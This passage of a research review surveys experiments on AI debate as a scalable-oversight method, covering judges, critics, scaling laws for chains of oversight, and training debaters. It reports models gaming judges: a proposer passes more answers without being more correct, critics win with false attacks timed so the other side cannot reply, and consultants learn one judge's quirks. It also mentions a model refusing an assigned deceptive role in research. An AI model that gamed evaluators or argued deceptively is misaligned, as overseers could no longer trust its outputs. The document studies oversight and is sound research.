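| Judge | Debate against unaided judge, hidden text | Debate against unaided judge, closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The QuALITY result therefore also held for other hidden texts and a different family of models. But every judge did best when it read the text itself. This was true even of Gemma 7B, which was much weaker than the two models debating.

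On closed questions, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Of these two, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate, and its p-value would rise above 0.05 after a correction for even two comparisons. Any benefit was small. Later work on code, logic and maths suggests a possible reason. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports gains where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

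On the image questions, the judge's accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from its unaided accuracy (p = 0.11). With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The result also provides little evidence about weak overseers, because the judge was as capable as the debaters.

Debate's consistent lead over consultancy is less impressive on closed questions. A judge who can already answer many of the questions can be misled by a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time, so debate can beat consultancy just by misleading the judge less often.

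To see why debates failed, the researchers read 24 closed-question debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. On the logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error in 11 of 12 cases, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. On TruthfulQA, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question in six of 12 cases. The judge was inattentive in two others, and the honest debater argued badly in two. Human judges of QuALITY debates had more often gone wrong because the honest side left out important evidence. A better debater may not be able to fix the failures on the logic puzzles, because the judge usually had the information it needed and didn't use it.

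### Changes that made little difference

Kenton and colleagues tested whether changing the setup would help. Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect. It also didn't matter whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn, even though writing second gives a debater the last word. Showing the judge six worked examples brought no consistent improvement.

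Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Judges also tended to favour the answer in a particular position, more so in debate than when answering alone. Randomising the order gave the same average accuracy as judging every question in both orders, and required half as many judgements.

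The most discouraging result was that judges were no more accurate when debaters used the best of four drafts than when they wrote only one, although the debaters were rated more persuasive. This matters because best-of-N selection is a substitute for training debaters to win that takes less compute. Kenton and colleagues describe this result, and the finding that extra rounds did not help, as mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Their selection was weaker than that of Khan and colleagues in that they used four drafts instead of 16. They also asked the debater model to compare the drafts with one another instead of estimating a judge's reaction to each.

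### When the advisor chooses the answer

A model in training would usually defend the answer it rates as most likely to be right. If that answer is wrong and the judge accepts it, training rewards the mistake. To measure this risk, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, an idea they took from Fabien Roger, with a new format they called open debate.

The researchers used existing sessions for open consultancy and open debate. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each question on its own, with the hidden text if there was one. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the advisor was defending the model's answer. For open debate, they used the same transcripts as ordinary debate, labelled the debater defending the model's answer the "protagonist", and sorted the transcripts by whether that answer was right. The model was right on 88% of hidden-text questions,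 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by the advisor's right and wrong choices. In open debate, judges rejected the protagonist's wrong answers much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

An invented example shows why the trade-off can be worthwhile. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 closed questions correctly. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

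| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75.6 of 84 | 67.2 of 84 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 1.6 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Judge accuracy | 77.2% | 75.2% |

The judge is more accurate with consultancy here, but only because the advisor is usually right. Consultancy is useless as a training signal because wrong answers are rewarded as often as right ones. In debate, right answers are rewarded 80% of the time and wrong ones 50%, so training pushes the model towards right answers.

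The actual results were similar. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was about equally accurate in both formats on closed questions and images, while the weaker judges did worse in debate on closed questions. But debate was clearly better at exposing the stronger model's mistakes.

This is probably the study's best evidence for debate, because it doesn't rely on an advisor who is wrong half the time. But the comparison covers only open debate and open consultancy. On closed questions, an unaided judge would also have picked a different answer from the stronger model in some cases where that model was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how many rejections the opponent's arguments contributed to.

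### More persuasive debaters, smaller gains

Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same pattern across their tasks by pitting five debaters against one another: the four models, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose from four drafts. The debaters made only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged.

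All five were more persuasive when they defended right answers. On hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts and had a slightly larger advantage when defending the right answer. On closed questions, the debaters' ratings were closer together, accuracy changed little, and the advantage did not clearly grow with rating. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who cannot see the text depends on the debaters for facts, while a judge who can see the whole problem depends on them less. They conclude that the earlier finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

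The ratings may also be distorted. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspect that models favour arguments from their own model family.

### Why the researchers stayed optimistic

Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would have been judges doing significantly better with debate than unaided, or even matching the accuracy of judges who read the hidden text. They did not think they had found either result, but they remained optimistic for two reasons.

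One limitation is that the experiments used prompted models without training any of them. The theory behind debate concerns debaters that have learned to play well from a judge's rewards, and prompted models may be far from that point. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the negative and positive results equally. As in the earlier studies, honesty training may also have weakened the debater assigned the wrong answer.

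The other reason is that developers tune models to answer questions directly, and the benchmarks they use to compare tuning methods mostly test the same skill. Judging a debate is less familiar, so the unaided judge has an advantage that a little training in judging might remove. Judges ignored many corrections on the logic puzzles, which fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues' later finding that debate helped people but mostly not weaker models fits it too. If models are poor substitutes for human judges, a null result with model judges is weaker evidence about people.

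### A judge who cannot see the picture

The image task in the DeepMind study involved no hidden information. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, hid the picture from the judge, as in the 2018 pixel game, but their debaters argued in words, which could be false.

The debaters were four open models that can process images, each with about 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It was weaker than the debaters only because it could not see the images, and it probably reasoned better than they did.

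Adhikari and Lapata had all four models answer questions from three benchmarks: MME, which has yes-or-no questions about perception and simple reasoning; MMMU; and MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. Whenever two models gave different answers, each defended its own rather than an assigned side. Pairs disagreed on between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the questions, depending on the benchmark and the pair.

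One question was whether a blue umbrella was under a black one in a photograph of a canal boat. Each debater wrote a description of the photograph, and the two then argued for two rounds. Adhikari and Lapata reproduce the judge's instructions, which were to list each side's premises and score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and detail. The judge kept the premises with top marks and checked them against the same debater's description. This procedure can catch a debater who contradicts itself, but not one who invents consistent details. On multiple-choice questions, the judge could also reject both answers.

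In the consultancy condition, one model defended its own answers to the same questions, and the judge questioned it. This was open consultancy, but the consultant was often wrong because the models disagreed on every question. The table shows accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another.

| Model | Model alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
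| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

Molmo-O was usually wrong when it disagreed with another model, so a judge could do much better than Molmo-O just by often siding with its opponent. The large gains over the weaker models are therefore an easier test of debate than a gain over the best debater, Qwen2.5-VL. Debate was 5.5 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL alone on questions where the debaters disagreed. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with each of the other models on about 37% of questions on average, so the gain across all questions would be about two points. Results were worse when one model was much more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME.

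The main comparison does not include the judge answering without help or after reading only the two descriptions. A good reasoner might get much of the benefit from the descriptions alone, just as quotations without arguments helped readers in the 2022 experiments.

Debate did help the judge tell which models to believe. Models won debates about as often as they were right, but in consultancy all except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge far more often than they were right. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in open consultancy.

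Adhikari and Lapata then trained models on the judge's verdicts, without using an answer key. They extracted a short chain of reasoning from each of the judge's explanations and taught the models to produce that reasoning and the judge's answer when shown the image and question. They tested each model on a benchmark they had left out of its training. The table gives overall accuracy across the three benchmarks.

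| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy verdicts | Trained on debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

Training on debate verdicts improved all four models overall, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which had not taken part in the debates. However, Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista fell from 56.7% to 53.0%.

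Debate may account for only part of the improvement. For the three stronger models, training on consultancy verdicts produced between half and nine tenths of the gain from training on debate verdicts, and debate added only 0.6 to 2 points beyond consultancy. All the training examples came from a larger reasoning model's explanations, and imitating those may help whatever the format. Debate made a big difference only for LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, which got worse when trained on consultancy verdicts.

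### As the gap between judge and debaters grows

Kenton and colleagues had only four judges, so they could not say much about how far a judge can fall behind the debaters before oversight fails. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this with 13 models, pairing every judge with every debater. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and their models' ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377.

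Each model also received two Elo ratings specific to debate, one as a judge and one as a debater. The judge wins by choosing the correct answer, so the difference between a judge's rating and a debater's predicts the judge's accuracy.

The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On every dataset except BoolQ, more capable models were better judges. Debater ratings barely changed with the model's general ability, as one might expect if a stronger model improves both sides' arguments equally.

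Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that very persuasive debaters would not overwhelm a good judge. Still, stronger debaters neither helped nor hurt judges here, which is a weaker result than Khan and colleagues' finding that they made judges more accurate. The judges' improvement also does not show that debate was useful. Nothing is hidden from the judge on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, so a more capable judge would probably have done better even without debate.

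Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 72% chance each would both succeed 52% of the time. For each gap in general ability, they calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success.

For a gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success with debate, which is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. The estimates for their three other games were much lower: 13.5% for finding a hidden liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation. However, random play almost never wins these games. For debate, the estimated chance falls as the gap grows and levels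 off near 50%. Since debater ratings are almost flat, this decline must come mainly from starting with a weaker judge rather than from facing more persuasive debaters.

The estimate also assumes that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the range of models tested, and the strongest and weakest of those were only 274 points apart. With 20 questions per dataset, one verdict changes a pairing's accuracy by five percentage points, which is more than the estimated margin over chance.

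## Code, logic and maths when nothing is hidden from the judge

Someone who asks an AI system for a program can read every line of it and still miss the bug. People who supervise very capable systems will probably face this problem more often than the one the QuALITY judges faced, which was that they had not read the story. When the judge can see everything, debaters have to get the judge to understand or check something, because a well-chosen quotation is not enough. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped little on such questions, and several groups have since looked for the conditions under which it does help.

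### Non-programmers judging code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a much larger gap in ability between debaters and judges than earlier experiments had. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who could not program judged arguments between language models about code. All five had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments.

Judges saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. They could use a search engine. Each person judged two debates and two consultancies per pilot.

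| Questions | Model arguing | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (easy) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| APPS (harder) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function, which looks like a base-conversion routine but subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and 3, it returns 222, whereas 8 in base 3 is 22.

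Judges did too well in consultancy for the team's purpose, which was to simulate experts who can exploit a layperson's ignorance. Such experts should often fool the judge when they defend a wrong answer, but these models rarely did. For example, one function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world", and the consultant had to argue that the count was 1. It appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, which revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 66% when the consultant defended the right one.

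Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. The researchers removed the hints and gave the dishonest model a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, but it still made obvious mistakes. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest side then made more mistakes too. Judges also hardly used the search engine, although a capable liar could have invented Python rules that a non-programmer would have had to look up.

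The team stopped there and did not count the results against debate, because an experiment without competent liars cannot show whether debate protects against them. That seems right, and with only ten sessions per format, a single verdict changes accuracy by ten percentage points anyway. The team suggested building models that can mislead a judge throughout a conversation.

### School maths

In August 2024, *inference only debate experiments using math problems* reported a larger test with language models in every role. Three researchers took 100 school maths problems from GSM8K and generated a wrong answer with a plausible solution for each. Seven models debated in a single turn, and the four judges ranged from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o.

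The results resembled those of Kenton and colleagues. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate, although they had on QuALITY.

Judges also seemed to favour related models, though not consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked itself as the best debater, and Llama 2 7B ranked the larger Llama 2 13B first. But GPT-4o ranked itself fifth of seven, and Llama 3 8B ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above itself. GPT-4o finished in the bottom three with every judge despite being one of the strongest models, so a debater's rating in this study is a poor measure of its ability at maths.

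The same researchers got a more favourable result the following year in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025). They again used 100 GSM8K problems, but gave some of the debaters a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not have. They measured how much better an agent scores by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Converted into probabilities, their figures imply that the judge put about 81% on the right answer on average when unaided, and 84% to 86% after a debate. In consultancy, the advantage of arguing for the right answer was less than a third of what it was with the unaided judge.

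This time, more persuasive debaters did increase the advantage of truth. The study used one judge and only three underlying debater models, so it is not conclusive, but it shows that the earlier null result depended on the models or the set-up. It also found no effect from longer debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the problems may have been too simple to need them.

### Faulty tests and credulous judges

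In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates in which models wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles, and the judge could accept or reject each one. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Judges usually did as well or better when they saw the solutions without any arguments.

The worst results came from programming tasks where two copies of GPT-5-mini each proposed a solution. The judge, GPT-5-nano, endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments, 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge that sees two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right.

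Elasky and colleagues later attributed much of debate's failure to beat the solutions alone on programming tasks to faulty tests. They had models review all 1,140 tasks in the dataset, and the models flagged problems in 646. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test was written to accept only nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten and the judge accepted it, so the judge was marked wrong. Faulty tests cannot explain everything, because debate also failed to beat the solutions alone on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have exact answers.

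### A critic who may agree

In their main study, Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems with better tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether the solution is correct and why. The two then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

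Since proposers were right more often than not, a judge could score well by accepting everything. The researchers therefore report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m),

where c is the number of solutions that rightly received the label, w the number that wrongly received it and m the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If proposers are right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for the label "incorrect" is zero.

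In the table, "alone" is the share of problems each model solves by itself, and the last column gives the gain in hundredths with its 95% confidence interval.

| Debater and judge | Task | Alone: debater / judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
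| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three pairings and made no clear difference to the other two, where the data rule out a gain of more than about four points. In the three it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3% of all cases in consultancy to 8.3% in debate, and judges did not reject correct solutions more often.

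The extra text alone does not explain the gain. When the researchers showed the two Qwen judges two independent consultants on the programming problems, the larger judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse. They did not run this check on the puzzles.

One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program has to build a tree, a branching structure of points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. For three points, the smallest total is 5, because the top point's subtree contains all three points and the other two subtrees contain one each. The proposer's program wrongly treated any total of at least 3 as possible. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the supplied examples and a trivial case, found no fault and accepted it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried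 three points with a total of 3, saw the program fail and rejected it.

### What separates success from failure

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it.

The critic's advantage is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairings. In the other two, its advantage was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models. A more obvious measure, whether the debater model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict where debate would help. This was true of the debater in every pairing, but it doesn't help a judge who can check solutions equally well.

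The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judges had done independent checking, such as tracing the code or testing a new input.

| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but misreported what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The code had no such case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

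The evidence for the checking requirement is weaker than the evidence for the critic's advantage. Nobody compared the reviewer's labels with human ones, and the two requirements failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot separate their effects. If a judge copied the critic without checking anything, its gain would equal the critic's advantage, and that advantage would still predict where debate helps.

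Judges do seem to copy critics often. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. An update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic being better at classifying, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems.

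This is a serious limitation for oversight. Copying a well-informed critic improves the labels as long as the critic is honest, but the judge's role is to guard against a critic that isn't. Critics in the study usually erred by endorsing wrong solutions. They seldom rejected correct puzzle solutions, but they rejected correct programming solutions in 3% to 11% of all cases, often because they traced the code incorrectly. Judges who cannot run the program may find such a trace convincing.

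### Better judges and simpler instructions

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pairing with a judge as strong as the debaters, and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently. These instructions sometimes led the smaller judge to invent bugs in correct programs.

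| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores barely changed, while consultancy scores rose with a better judge or a better prompt. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing, so they describe their gains as ranging from 7 to 16 points. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so a weak baseline may also explain part of those gains. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because the judge then gave more verdicts that the software could not read.

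Debate is therefore most useful when the judge is clearly weaker than the critic but can still follow the criticism. This is encouraging for supervising stronger systems, although results from the study's smallest judges suggest that debate stops helping below some level of ability.

### Rebuttals and the maths extension

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the solution and this opening. With the smallest judge, the rebuttals moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, without improving its macro-F1. For labelling solutions, a single critique would be about as good as a full debate and take considerably less computation. The experiment doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training.

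The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* left out maths because models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic could therefore find a real flaw even when the answer was right. The paper reported that this also happened on recently published olympiad problems, so memorised answers were not the whole explanation. The researchers nevertheless added results from three sets of olympiad problems in June 2026.

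| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy for the first two pairings, for a total of five successes in eight combinations of models and tasks. The gpt-oss models benefited from debate here but not on code, so debate's success depends on the task as well as the models.

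The maths results look weaker when compared with those of a judge who sees only the solution. The gpt-oss judge did no better with debate than with the solution alone, and the smallest judge did worse. In both cases, the proposer's one-sided defence had lowered the judge's performance, and debate reversed some or all of that drop. Debate improved on the solution alone only in the larger Qwen pairing. On code and puzzles, where the main gains occurred, debate also beat the solution-only judge by at least 15 points in all three successful pairings.

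### Is it still debate?

In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary. The researcher called the method "a scaffolded grader" and argued that scalable oversight research needs to test debaters who are trying to defeat each other.

The researchers agreed that their format is not adversarial. They had let the critic choose so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they plan to train models both in this format and in zero-sum debate. Under their proposed rewards, the proposer and critic compete when they disagree, and when they agree they get nothing, or a penalty if both are wrong. The plan is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection to the existing results, which show that an independent second opinion can help a weaker judge but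 don't test whether an honest debater beats a determined liar.

Weak judges may do better with a less adversarial format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisors worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisors, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

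The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Judges score higher on macro-F1 when they use both labels, and consultancy makes them accept more solutions, so debate could score higher even if judges were guessing under both methods. For the larger Qwen pairing on the programming problems, the researchers calculated that guessing at the observed acceptance rates would produce a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 they had found. Plain accuracy was also higher with debate, by 7.6 points for that pairing and by about 11 for each of the two puzzle pairings.

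They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions a judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A judge that guesses scores zero on average, however often it accepts. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows why J is suited to comparing models. If two models truly differ by 10 points in how often they are right, a judge with a J of 0.6 will measure a difference of 6 points on average. Debate's advantage remained significant on this measure in all five successful combinations, though its size depended on the metric.

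The small number of pairings is harder to address. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. The maths extension added three results but no new models. Every judge also came from the same family as its critic, and another commenter pointed out that such models may understand each other unusually well or share blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots more likely and said they would test judges and critics from different families. Until then, they advise anyone who wants to use debate for labelling to try it first on a small set of problems with known answers, measure the critic's advantage and read how the judge uses the criticism.

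## Training models to win debates

Most of the experiments described so far tested models without training them. A few teams have tried the original 2018 proposal of rewarding a model for winning debates against itself, first on QuALITY stories and, since 2026, mainly on maths.

### The training loop

In a typical proposer-critic set-up, one model plays both sides. It receives a problem and writes a solution, then receives the solution with a different prompt and writes a criticism. A judge, usually a weaker model that does not change during training, reads both and decides whether the solution is right. If the proposer's reward is r, between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is 1 − r, so one side can gain only if the other loses. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded responses more likely in each role, and the updated model plays the next batch of debates.

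Researchers can test whether debate training has worked by checking whether the judge reaches more accurate verdicts or whether the model's own solutions are right more often. The second test matters more, because users will see only the model's opening answer.

The two can move in opposite directions. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, a the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Then

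proposer's average reward = pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b),

judge accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Suppose 90% of solutions are right, but aggressive critics have taught the proposer to expect rejection because the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is then 36.5% accurate, worse than a coin toss. But a right solution still earns six times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. This holds whenever Youden's J, the acceptance rate for right solutions (a) minus the rate for wrong ones (b), is above zero.

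The formula also shows the danger that a proposer will raise its reward by getting more wrong solutions past the judge (increasing b) instead of by solving more problems (increasing p). Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems against a model judge, with no critic. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

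### Early training on hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, described an early attempt at debate training in a 2023 progress update. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a QuALITY story, which the judge could not read. Neither copy saw the other's argument, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The format was therefore closer to double consultancy than to debate. The winner's reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that difference.

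Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested it on 500 others. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite similar training, so the first judge did not improve by learning to guess answers from the wording of the questions.

These figures average over the same collection of weak and strong debaters at each stage. The gain of 4.6 points therefore shows that the judge improved, but not that training the debaters helped. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' Elo ratings. Accuracy did depend heavily on whether the two debaters were equally strong, although the most trained judge coped better with mismatches.

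*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a New York University study, finished training its judge before training the debaters. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this tuning, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

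The debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B. It first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then went through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer. For two speeches with rewards r₁ and r₂, the training target was

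preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If the judge is 70% confident after the first speech and 50% after the second, the model should prefer the first with 80% probability. If the figures are 52% and 50%, the target is only 53.5%, so the model learns little from near-ties. The researchers never told the debater which answers were correct.

After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was also about 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 new questions when the trained model debated a copy of itself. Consultants trained in a similar way convinced the judge in 50% of sessions, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The result extends the findings of Khan and colleagues, who selected persuasive arguments without any training.

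Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the debaters at different stages of training, their win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the original judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge. But the debaters had not learned much about refutation. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, in which neither side answers the other.

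Both studies assigned debaters their sides, so neither could show whether debate training improves a model's own answers. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters under the prover-estimator rules and found almost no learning, but the models struggled even to divide a question into related subclaims.

### Better solutions, false criticism

In 2026, a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, let the proposer choose its own answer. The team used the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged. The critic spoke once in the shorter format, while in the longer one the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. For comparison, the team trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the correct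 answers.

With the weak judge, both debate formats produced more accurate proposers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start.

Critics learned to win with false attacks. After the first 50 steps of training in the longer format, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. Critics called every solution incomplete or inadequate, in harsh and emotional language. They also learned to approve the solution in their first speech and denounce it in their last, when the proposer could no longer respond. The stronger judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more slowly.

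The proposers kept improving throughout, which is possible as long as right solutions are still accepted more often than wrong ones. The team treats its results as preliminary because it ran each method only once, worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and had not tested a critic that stays fixed while the proposer learns.

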